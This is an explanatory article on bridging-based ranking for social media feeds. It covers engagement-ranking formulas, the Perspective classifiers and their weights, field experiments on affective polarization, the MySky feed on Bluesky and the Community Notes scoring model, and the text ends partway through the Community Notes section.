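# Bridging-based ranking: promoting constructive posts, demoting moral outrage and identity attacks, and the evidence on its effects

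## What bridging-based ranking is and why it was proposed

Bridging-based ranking orders the posts and comments on a social media platform so that those likely to build understanding across a social divide appear near the top. Most of the research concerns the divide between Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Proponents offer it as an alternative to engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by the clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time that a model predicts each post will draw. Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher then at Harvard, made the case for bridging-based ranking in 2022. Researchers have since built it either by scoring the wording of posts or by looking for approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

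### How a feed gets its order

A large platform has far more posts than anyone could read. On X, formerly Twitter, about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred, according to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). Software called a recommender system selects the posts each user sees. It removes clearly illegal material, gathers candidate posts for the user, ranks them and adds advertising.

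The ordering step runs on predictions. X describes it in the documentation to the code behind its "For You" feed, which the company released in January 2026. Candidates come from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate in various ways, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities:

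score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The feed is the list of candidates sorted by that score. The company chooses the weights, which strongly affect the ranking. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Twitter's 2023 formula counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The formula did more than reward activity, though. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that it also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", and that platforms change their weights often.

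Such a score can favour an angry post. Suppose, for example, that a town is arguing over a homeless shelter. One resident writes that she opposes the shelter but that its supporters are right about deaths in winter. Another writes that the people behind the shelter have always despised the town. The score gives 1 point for a like, 2 for a share and 10 for a reply.

| Post | Like | Share | Reply | Score |
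|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 12% | 2% | 1% | 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.26 |
| Angry | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.60 |

The angry post ranks far above the measured one, although the user is only half as likely to like it. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because people reply to things that annoy them and the formula doesn't account for why they replied. If a reply weighed 1 instead of 10, the measured post would rank higher, with a score of 0.17 against 0.15.

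### What engagement ranking favours in practice

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's real feed behaved like this. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the team also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets shuffled together. The recent tweets served as the baseline because they reflect whom a person chose to follow, so a difference between the sets suggests an effect of the ranking.

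Milli and colleagues give their results in standard deviations (SD). An SD is the usual spread of answers in a sample, and researchers use it to compare effects on questions with different scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. The tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75 SD. They were also 0.24 SD more partisan and contained 0.24 SD more animosity toward a political out-group (the other side). After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about their out-group and slightly better, by 0.08 SD, about their own side.

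To check whether the engagement-based feed gives people what they want, the researchers also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so a feed can increase time spent while showing people political tweets they say they want less.

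The study has limits. It captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants, recruited through a crowd-working site, were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also measured how people felt right after reading single tweets, so its results cannot establish whether such reactions add up to lasting dislike.

Studies of what people share show a similar pattern. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the other political side was associated with about 67% higher odds of a share. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies covering 4.8 million messages and found that each additional moral-emotional word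 was associated with a 12% higher chance of sharing, a pattern called moral contagion. These are correlations, and *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn) had already questioned whether the usual correlational statistics suit data this noisy. The pattern also shifts with events. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024, solidarity with one's own side became a markedly better predictor of engagement, according to *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*.

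More recent data from X suggest how the ranking might come to favour such posts. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared each person's stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in the posts. Posts from accounts that people followed mostly matched their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30). The posts from those accounts that the algorithm promoted tended to run against users' values (−0.15), much more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users reply to posts to object, the algorithm counts the reply as interest, and more such posts arrive. This is plausible, but they have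 not tested it causally, and their labelled records of individual engagement come from only 149 participants.

Since clicks are a poor guide, a platform could instead rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten rated highest. The resulting feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The pool was small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of it, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that better personalisation alone will fix the problem. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets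 in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell without the tilt toward the reader's own side, which suggests that a ranking may need an explicit term for how people treat their opponents.

### Where the idea came from

*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed such a term. Ovadya was more concerned with how ranking affects what people write than with how it affects what they read. Ranking directs attention, which politicians, journalists and entertainers can turn into money and power. If sensational and divisive posts draw engagement, and engagement brings more attention, anyone who wants an audience has a reason to produce more of them, and careful work gets less attention. Ovadya acknowledged that this account was simplified and that the data for testing it were limited.

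Ovadya found the popular remedies too weak for the same reason. A chronological feed removes the extra boost for divisive posts, but it favours whoever posts most, and it doesn't work for products like YouTube's recommendations, where there may be no list of followed accounts to sort. Messaging services such as WhatsApp show messages in time order, and signs from Kenya, India and Brazil suggest they have many of the same problems. Another proposal would let each user pick a ranking system, perhaps from an outside supplier. That might suit readers, but it would probably do little to change the incentives of politicians and journalists.

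Ovadya's alternative was to reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. Suppose one article about immigration is likely to deepen division and another is likely to help opposing sides understand each other. An engagement-based system would favor whichever article holds the user's attention longer, probably the divisive one. A bridging-based system would rank the second article higher. This differs from showing people more posts from their opponents, which Ovadya noted can increase polarization.

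One objection is that this amounts to social engineering. Ovadya answered that every ordering, including a chronological one, influences what people write and who succeeds, so none is neutral. That seems right, but it leaves open who should choose the goal. Ovadya wanted the affected public to decide through democratic processes, with bridging as the default until then.

Ovadya and Luke Thorburn of King's College London then defined the idea in *Bridging Systems* (2023). They say the goal of bridging is to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides" and so make room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A system is bridging to the extent that the way it directs attention advances that goal. The same recommender could therefore be strongly bridging or extremely polarizing, depending on how heavily its operators weigh bridging signals against engagement.

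Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish destructive or "high" conflict, which erodes cooperation and can end in political violence, from healthy conflict, in which people argue over real differences. They want to reduce the destructive kind without interfering in the substance of public debate, and they reject the idea that bridging means getting everyone to believe the same things. By this standard, bridging succeeds if two people still disagree about abortion but learn that the other side's views are less extreme than they had thought, or stop thinking of each other as evil. It is much harder to say how far anger at a real injustice counts as destructive, and critics of bridging have pressed this point.

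### Scoring the words or counting the approval

Platforms can't measure mutual understanding directly. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that designers have to use proxies, which are things they can measure and hope are correlated with mutual understanding. The two versions of bridging-based ranking use different proxies.

Diverse approval ranks a post highly if people or groups who usually disagree both value it. Ovadya and Thorburn illustrate this with a population split between two parties. An engagement-based feed shows a user whatever similar users liked, regardless of how others reacted. Under diverse approval, the user first sees the post that members of both parties liked, even if its author belongs to the other party, and sees the most divisive post last. The method needs a record of how people reacted and a model of who tends to disagree with whom, but it does not need to parse the post.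 Ovadya saw this as an advantage because software often handles the local language poorly in the places where recommendation does the most harm, and may handle audio and video poorly too. Community Notes, the system on X that attaches reader-written context to posts, works on this principle.

Content-based bridging scores the text itself. The main example is a set of classifiers in Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Each classifier is a trained model that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to see a given quality in it. Some score texts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and others for insults, identity attacks or moral outrage. A platform can raise posts that score high on the welcome qualities, and can also lower posts that score high on the unwelcome ones. It can do this as soon as a post appears, before anyone has reacted to it.

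Perspective's bridging scores measure a post's wording, not whether people in both parties approved of it. They are based on the assumption that compassionate or well-reasoned wording is associated with approval across the divide, and whether it is remains an empirical question. A gentle, carefully argued post in favour of abortion rights could score very well and still please only one side. A rude joke about airline fees might score badly even if Democrats and Republicans both enjoyed it.

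In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in a six-month field experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. Two of their five alternative rankings reordered posts by Perspective scores. A third, called Diverse Approval, used a language model to predict whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. It targets approval from both sides but, despite its name, relies on the model's guesses instead of votes from actual partisans.

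### How researchers measure polarization

Most of these experiments measure success by affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other party. It differs from ideological polarization, which is how far apart people are on policy. Affective polarization suits the aims of bridging because people can come to dislike the other party less without changing their opinions.

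The standard tool is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100 degrees, also called points. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. To express a change in this gap in SDs, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation (SD) of the gaps in the sample. For illustration, assume an SD of 30 points. If a new ranking narrows the average gap by 1.5 points, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 30 = 0.05 SD. An effect of 0.2 SD would be 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

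The conversion works only within a single measure. Stray and colleagues combined thermometer ratings with questions about social distance, or how willing people are to have close contact with supporters of the other party. They report a fall of 0.027 SD on this combined index and of about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer gap. Because these are different measures, dividing one figure by the other does not give the SD of either. Milli and colleagues measured something else, how a reader felt about the other side just after one tweet. Stray and colleagues put the average growth of the thermometer gap over the past few decades at 0.6 degrees a year, so one degree equals a little more than a year and a half of that growth.

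## How Perspective's bridging scores work

Jigsaw originally built Perspective to find abusive comments. A publisher sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it could make someone leave the discussion. Jigsaw later added experimental classifiers for more than a dozen other qualities, and content-based bridging relies mainly on these.

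Human raters label thousands of comments for particular qualities, and Jigsaw trains a language model to predict their labels. The model then scores each new post from 0 to 1 on each quality. A formula combines those scores into a single number, and the feed shows the posts with the highest numbers first.

### From human labels to scores

*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) describes how Jigsaw made three early classifiers, for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories. Three to ten raters read each comment and marked whether it had the quality in question. The label is the share of raters who said yes, so a comment that six of ten raters called constructive has a label of 0.6.

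Jigsaw then fine-tuned a version of PaLM 2, a large language model that Google released in 2023. This version is encoder-only, so it converts text into numbers instead of writing a reply. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until its output for each training comment is close to the raters' label. The comments for the later set of classifiers came from sources including Reddit, Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites.

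Saltz and colleagues give the example of "What did you mean by that?", which might score 0.8 for seeking understanding because a reader would be about 80% likely to take it that way. The score therefore reflects how recognisable a quality is, not how strong it is. A one-line thank-you could score 0.9 for respect because nearly every reader would recognise it as respectful. The classifier also processes only the comment's text, not the conversation around it. "What did you mean by that?" may be a friendly question or the start of a fight, depending on what came before.

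### The qualities that raise or lower a post

Stray and colleagues used these classifiers for two of the rankings in their field experiment. "Uprank Bridging" used only the welcome qualities, while "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for unwelcome ones. The table lists the qualities with their weights in the second ranking. The AUC-ROC column shows how well each classifier matches human labels.

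| Quality | What it covers | AUC-ROC | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Specific or well-argued points that help readers understand the topic, made without disrespect or provocation | 0.87 | +1/6 |
| Personal story | A personal experience that backs up what the comment says | 0.95 | +1/6 |
| Affinity | Interests, motives or outlooks that the author shares with another person or group | 0.86 | +1/6 |
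| Compassion | Concern, empathy or support for how other people feel | 0.91 | +1/6 |
| Respect | Deference or appreciation, or an acknowledgement of another person's validity | 0.96 | +1/6 |
| Curiosity | Questions that try to understand a person or idea better | 0.87 | +1/6 |
| Nuance | Several points of view, or useful detail and context | 0.88 | dropped |
| Fearmongering | A deliberate attempt to alarm people about an issue | 0.93 | −1/6 |
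| Stereotyping | A claim about all members of a group, or about some unspecified part of it | 0.88 | −1/6 |
| Moral outrage | Anger, disgust or frustration at those who seem to violate the author's ethical standards | 0.93 | −1/18 |
| Scapegoating | Blaming someone for what others did wrong | 0.91 | −1/18 |
| Alienation | Casting someone as inferior or as an outsider, or setting "us" against "them" | 0.93 | −1/18 |
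| Toxicity | Rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that could make people leave | not listed | −1/8 |
| Identity attack | A negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity | 0.97 | −1/8 |
| Insult | An insulting or inflammatory comment about a person or group | 0.97 | −1/8 |
| Threat | A stated intention to hurt a person or group | not listed | −1/8 |

A post can score well without reaching across a political divide, and affinity is the clearest example. A Republican's post telling other Republicans how much they have in common fits the definition of affinity as well as one telling Democrats the same thing.

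The definition of respect seems to have become looser over time. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), who labelled part of the data, define it in *Annotator in the Loop* as regard or courtesy toward views that differ from the commenter's own. This is close to the aim of bridging. Stray and colleagues' later definition requires only appreciation or acknowledgement of others. But even in the earlier paper, one example of respect is a commenter thanking someone for teaching them a term, with no sign that the two disagreed.

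The definition of reasoning excludes disrespect, so rudeness can count twice against a well-argued post, by lowering its reasoning score and raising its toxicity or insult score.

Moral outrage is broader than abuse. *Annotator in the Loop* gives the example "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity," which attacks no particular person and contains no insult. In another example, the writer hopes that whoever caused some damage gets caught and has to pay for it. Both comments would lose points, even though many people would call them reasonable.

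### What an AUC-ROC of 0.93 means

AUC-ROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comment that has a given quality than to a randomly chosen comment that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off score, what share of the comments with the quality the classifier would catch and what share of the other comments it would wrongly flag.

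Suppose three outraged comments get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two calm ones get 0.5 and 0.1. The outraged comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an outraged and a calm comment, and the exception is the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.5. The AUC-ROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.93 for moral outrage means that the classifier would score the outraged comment higher in about 93 out of 100 such pairs.

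This is a sensible measure for ranking, which also depends on which post scores higher. But many of the pairs are easy to order, such as a furious rant and a tip about parking. A feed sorted by these scores also has to separate furious posts from merely firm ones, and a classifier can have a high average over all pairs without doing this well.

A classifier with a high AUC-ROC can also produce many false alarms when the quality it detects is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts contain an identity attack. At some cut-off, a classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 posts. About 85% of the 585 flagged posts then contain no identity attack. Stray and colleagues didn't apply a cut-off, so such errors didn't remove any posts, but a post wrongly given a high score would still have moved down.

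The source of these figures is not entirely clear either. Stray and colleagues attribute them to the test data from *Annotator in the Loop*, which has labels for only six qualities: reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage. The other eight figures must come from other data. For the six, the same set of comments is also described as training data. Jigsaw presumably trained the classifiers on one part and tested them on the rest, since Saltz and colleagues describe that procedure for the early versions. This standard procedure measures performance only on comments similar to the training data. The field experiment applied the classifiers to posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from 2024 and 2025, where they may have done worse.

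### Who labelled the comments

The classifiers learn what people in general would call moral outrage only if the raters resemble people in general. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues describe their raters and methods in unusual detail. They started with more than 20 concepts and ran two pilot studies on Prolific, a site where people do online tasks for pay. In each pilot, 40 workers rated a set of posts. The workers often disagreed at first, but agreement improved for almost all the concepts after the researchers rewrote the definitions. The pilots helped the researchers choose the six qualities for the main study.

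For that study, the researchers took 11,973 comments from Civil Comments that readers had posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. The welcome and unwelcome qualities are both uncommon in ordinary comments, so the researchers first used an existing Jigsaw model to pick out comments that were likely to have them. They also adjusted the selection as they went, for example by leaving comments that contained "Trudeau" or "Canada" out of later batches to reduce the amount of Canadian politics.

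In *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, Wheelock, Friedman and colleagues report that they hired raters in the United States through a staffing agency instead of using anonymous online workers. The raters were in two groups of four, though the paper gives the total as seven. They worked part-time for ten weeks, starting at $15 an hour. They trained together, argued over examples and helped revise the definitions, which the researchers then finalized. After that, each group met weekly with a researcher to discuss difficult cases. Raters had to judge at least 30 comments an hour, which allowed two minutes to rate each comment on all six qualities, and some regularly did 60. Each comment got four ratings.

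The researchers asked raters to think about what the comment's author felt and intended, and to set aside their own reactions. This doesn't quite match the official definition of a score, which is how likely a reader is to see the quality in the comment. For example, an author may sincerely ask a question that most readers would take as a taunt.

To measure agreement, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters actually disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

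alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If raters disagree on 20% of comparisons and chance would produce 40%, alpha is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The researchers compared their results with an earlier dataset of similar size, in which crowd workers had rated comments separately from a template.

| Quality | Ordinary crowd rating | Raters who trained and met together |
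|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Respect | no earlier data | 0.489 |
| Compassion | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

Agreement was higher for every quality that could be compared, by 0.248 on average. For moral outrage, disagreement fell from 70% of the chance level to about 47%. That is a large improvement, but agreement is still modest. None of the six qualities reaches an alpha of 0.667, which a common rule of thumb sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

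Schmer-Galunder and colleagues also did not randomly assign the same comments to the two methods, so some of the difference may come from the comments themselves. They noticed that agreement on reasoning and compassion dropped in weeks with more toxic comments because there were so few examples to find. They also point out that alpha measures whether raters agree with one another, not whether they are right. People who discuss hard cases every week will probably come to agree more, whether or not outsiders would accept their shared reading.

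The classifier can reach an AUC-ROC of 0.93 for moral outrage even though the raters agreed only moderately, because AUC-ROC compares the classifier with the raters' combined judgment, in which some individual errors cancel out. Alpha, which measures agreement among the raters, counts every disagreement between individuals.

So it matters who was in the group. Seven raters answered a survey about their backgrounds. Three described themselves as very liberal, three as slightly liberal, and one preferred not to say. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area and had at least a bachelor's degree. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that the range of views was narrow, but they write that one rater identified as left of centre and none as centrist or right of centre, while their own survey shows six liberals.

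This is a weakness for a tool meant to help Democrats and Republicans get along. Judging moral outrage means recognising which ethical standard an author thinks someone has broken. Liberal raters might find that easier when the subject is police violence than when it is abortion, or they might be quicker to see hostility in a conservative's anger. One rater reported that it was very hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics. This doesn't prove that the classifiers treat conservatives unfairly, because the raters supplied only part of the training data and were trying to take the author's point of view. But testing the classifiers against these raters' labels can't detect a bias that all the raters shared. Classifiers of this kind also risk misjudging posts because of their dialect or because they mention an identity.

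### From fifteen scores to one ranking

Stray and colleagues combined the scores with this formula:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging is the average of the six welcome qualities, so each has a weight of 1/6. Toxicity is the average of the scores for toxicity itself, identity attack, insult and threat. The formula subtracts half of this average, so each of the four scores has a weight of −1/8.

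Persuasion gives equal weight to fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation. Stray and colleagues averaged those last three because the classifiers' outputs were strongly correlated, and separate weights would have counted much the same thing three times. After the halving, each of persuasion's three components has a weight of −1/6. Moral outrage is a third of the combined score, so its own weight is −1/18.

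The positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so a post's overall score can in theory run from −1 to 1. Moral outrage has little effect on its own, since even an outrage score of 1 lowers the overall score by less than 0.06, which a modest amount of curiosity or compassion can offset. But because outrage is correlated with scapegoating and alienation, an outraged post will usually lose points for those as well. If all three scores are 0.9, they lower the overall score by 2.7 ÷ 18 = 0.15.

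An identity attack is likely to lower a post's score a good deal more than outrage does, because it would often count as an insult and as toxic too, and the formula gives each of the three its full weight of 1/8. A post that scores 0.9 on all three loses 2.7 ÷ 8, or about 0.34. The researchers chose these weights, and a platform could set them differently.

Two invented posts show how this works. In post A, a nurse describes a night on an understaffed ward and says the managers responsible should be ashamed. In post B, someone politely thanks a neighbour for recommending a plumber.

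| Scores | Post A: angry account | Post B: polite thank-you |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Personal story | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Affinity | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Compassion | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Respect | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Sum of welcome qualities** | **1.8** | **1.5** |
| Fearmongering + stereotyping | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Moral outrage + scapegoating + alienation | 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8 | 0 |
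| Toxicity + insult + identity attack + threat | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.8 | 0 |

On the welcome qualities alone, post A gets 1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.30 and post B gets 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25. Uprank Bridging would therefore put the nurse's account first. With the penalties, the result for post A is:

0.30 − 0.5/6 − 1.8/18 − 0.8/8 = 0.30 − 0.083 − 0.10 − 0.10 ≈ 0.02

Post B, the thank-you, has no penalties and stays at 0.25, so Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic would rank it first. The moral outrage penalty alone (0.9 ÷ 18 = 0.05) would have left the two posts tied. The penalties for scapegoating, alienation and the other scores push the nurse's account well below Post B.

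Whether this is an improvement depends on what people want from a feed. The thank-you is pleasant and inoffensive, but it does little for understanding between people who disagree. The nurse's account might do more, despite its tone. The formula can't account for this because it has no term for how important a subject is or who would learn from the post.

Averaging also favours posts that show every quality weakly over posts that show one quality strongly. A post with an excellent argument and nothing else might score 0.9 for reasoning and 0 for the other five qualities, for an average of 0.15. A post that scores 0.3 on all six would average 0.30.

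During the field experiment, each participant's browser sent posts to the researchers' server for sorting. On X and Reddit, a batch contained the first 50 posts the platform had chosen for that person. On Facebook, which delivers posts in small groups, the server sorted 10 posts first and then another 35. The two rankings also sorted comments. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. If a photo or video had a written description, the researchers added it to the post's text. On Facebook, AI often wrote these descriptions.

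On average, posts moved by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50, so participants saw their posts in a very different order. But neither ranking added or removed posts. The platform's own system, which predicts engagement, still decided which posts were in the batch. If all 50 were hostile, the new ranking could only put the least hostile one at the top.

### Why nuance and profanity dropped out

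Stray and colleagues had also planned to reward nuance. They removed it from both rankings because the classifier responded mostly to comment length, which they blame on poor training data. Their main text still describes the more successful ranking as promoting nuance, along with compassion and personal stories, but according to the list of weights, that ranking did not use it.

The nuance classifier was dropped, although its AUC-ROC of 0.88 was slightly better than those of the reasoning and curiosity classifiers, which were kept. Comments that cover several points of view tend to be long. If raters mostly apply the nuance label to long comments, a classifier can match their labels quite well by measuring length, and the test will not reveal this. On a real feed, such a classifier would promote rambling posts and pass over short ones that are fair to both sides.

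The same doubt applies to reasoning, but less strongly. In the 2024 study by Saltz and colleagues, the comments that ranked highest for constructiveness (an earlier name for nearly the same quality) were typically longer than those in the other rankings. Good arguments take space, so this doesn't show that the classifier is faulty. A fair check would compare comments of equal length.

Stray and colleagues also dropped some of the planned penalties. The classifiers for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation wrongly flagged too many constructive posts. This makes sense for profanity, since people also swear when they sympathise with a friend or tell a story. The researchers kept the general toxicity score, though it may react to some of the same words. They left out severe toxicity, which was nearly identical to toxicity, and a planned classifier called power appeal, which was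 never built.

### Perspective's closure and possible replacements

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective, including these classifiers, after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new access requests in February. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has become more capable, there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it wants to work on other problems. It won't help users move to another service, though it says Perspective has inspired other tools.

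Unless Google releases the models, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the two Perspective rankings exactly. Wheelock and colleagues released the labelled comments from *Annotator in the Loop* without copyright restrictions, so anyone can still use them to train a new classifier or test another model on the same six qualities. A classifier trained on them would reflect the raters' narrow range of political views.

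The most obvious replacement is a general-purpose language model. Instead of collecting thousands of labels, a developer describes the quality in a sentence and asks the model to score a post for it. The developer can change the definition by editing that sentence, whereas Jigsaw would have needed new ratings and more training. Stray and colleagues used this approach for other rankings in the same experiment. For one, they used a single long prompt to ask OpenAI's GPT-4o, among many other things, whether a post provoked outrage and whether it promoted trust, empathy or understanding across the political spectrum. They also instructed the model to watch for sarcasm and explain any attached images.

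The researchers' server had half a second to return a sorted feed. Perspective's classifiers could score a whole batch within that limit. GPT-4o was too slow, so it rated posts in advance, and a smaller, faster model did the work required while the user waited. Newer models are cheaper and faster, and a platform could score each post once, when it appears, and reuse the score for every reader.

Accuracy needs more care because it is easy to write a prompt and assume it works. For the GPT-4o ranking, team members read posts with different scores and set the cut-offs by hand. They did not systematically check the model's scores for another ranking. A general model could also share the nuance classifier's weakness, such as giving longer posts higher scores, and only a comparison with human judgments would show this.

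Some members of the team are also building a feed that people can use now. They announced the project, GreenEarth, in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, partly because people kept asking whether any platform would adopt such a ranking and whether they could try it. GreenEarth develops open-source recommendation software for the AT Protocol, the technical standard behind the social network Bluesky. Bluesky users can choose feeds made by outsiders, so the team doesn't need a platform to change its own ranking.

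The feed had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, when it was renamed from GreenEarth to MySky. Stray (2026) explains in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that most people had thought GreenEarth was a feed about climate change. The research project behind it, at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University, is still called GreenEarth. Anyone with a Bluesky account can use MySky (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). The team wants others to copy it, and Stray (2026) argues in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* that at least one such algorithm should be open for everyone to use and study.

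MySky gathers posts from accounts a user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts by authors or on topics the user has engaged with, and popular posts from the rest of Bluesky. It ranks them partly by whether they seem constructive. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process, and users can adjust the feed. In the field experiment, by contrast, the researchers fixed the weights and participants could not change them.

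The project also treats anger differently from the Perspective formula, under which moral outrage lowers a post's score whatever the cause. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) stresses that both anger and strong disagreement can be constructive, and that MySky tries to separate conflict that helps people relate to each other from conflict that only provokes more reactions. This distinction is closer to what Ovadya and Thorburn meant by healthy conflict, but it is also harder to apply. Raters who had trained together for weeks agreed only moderately on whether a comment expressed moral outrage, and they would probably find it even harder to agree on whether the outrage did any good.

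## Ranking by approval from both sides

To rank posts by diverse approval, a designer has to decide how to combine the two sides' approval into one number and how to tell who is on which side.

### The lower of two approval rates

The simplest rule scores a post by its approval on whichever side likes it less. The table compares three invented posts.

| Post | Democrats who like it | Republicans who like it | Average | Lower rate | Product |
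|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party rally | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Road repairs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Missing child found | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0.45 |

The rally post ranks above the one about road repairs by average approval, 55 to 50, but below it by the lower of the two parties' approval rates, 20 to 50. More likes from Democrats wouldn't raise that lower rate, so the rally post's author would have to win over some Republicans. But using only the lower rate leaves out a good deal of information. The post about the missing child ties with the one about road repairs, although far more Democrats like it. Multiplying the two rates would rank the missing-child post higher.

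*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes public consultation platforms that use each rule. Remesh, which the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lower approval rate. Polis, which informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, multiplies the rates.

The two rules can rank posts differently when one group is larger. Suppose a forum has 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans, and two posts get 60 likes each. The first gets 42 likes from Democrats and 18 from Republicans, which is 60% of each party. The second gets 30 from each, which is 43% of the Democrats and all of the Republicans. The lower-rate rule ranks the first post higher (0.60 against 0.43), while the product rule ranks the second higher (0.43 against 0.36). A platform where one party is larger therefore has to decide whether to weight the parties by size or equally.

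Both rules also require knowing which group each person belongs to. Remesh's organisers usually name the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians. Polis sorts participants into clusters by how they vote. Social media companies rarely know their users' party, so Community Notes estimates each person's viewpoint from their past ratings.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter launched Community Notes as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a note appeared under the post if a large enough share of its raters found it helpful (84%, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their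 own side and reject those by opponents, so a big enough faction could get its notes published without anyone else's support.

On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced this with a model that predicts every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general mean, which reflects how generous ratings are overall. The rater term, i_u, is high for someone who finds most notes helpful. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, and their product is positive if the viewpoints match and negative if they clash. The note term, i_n, captures the approval that a shared viewpoint can't explain.

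The note term decides whether the note appears, and Bertani and colleagues give the threshold as 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful. Notes in between stay marked "needs more ratings", and ordinary users never see them.

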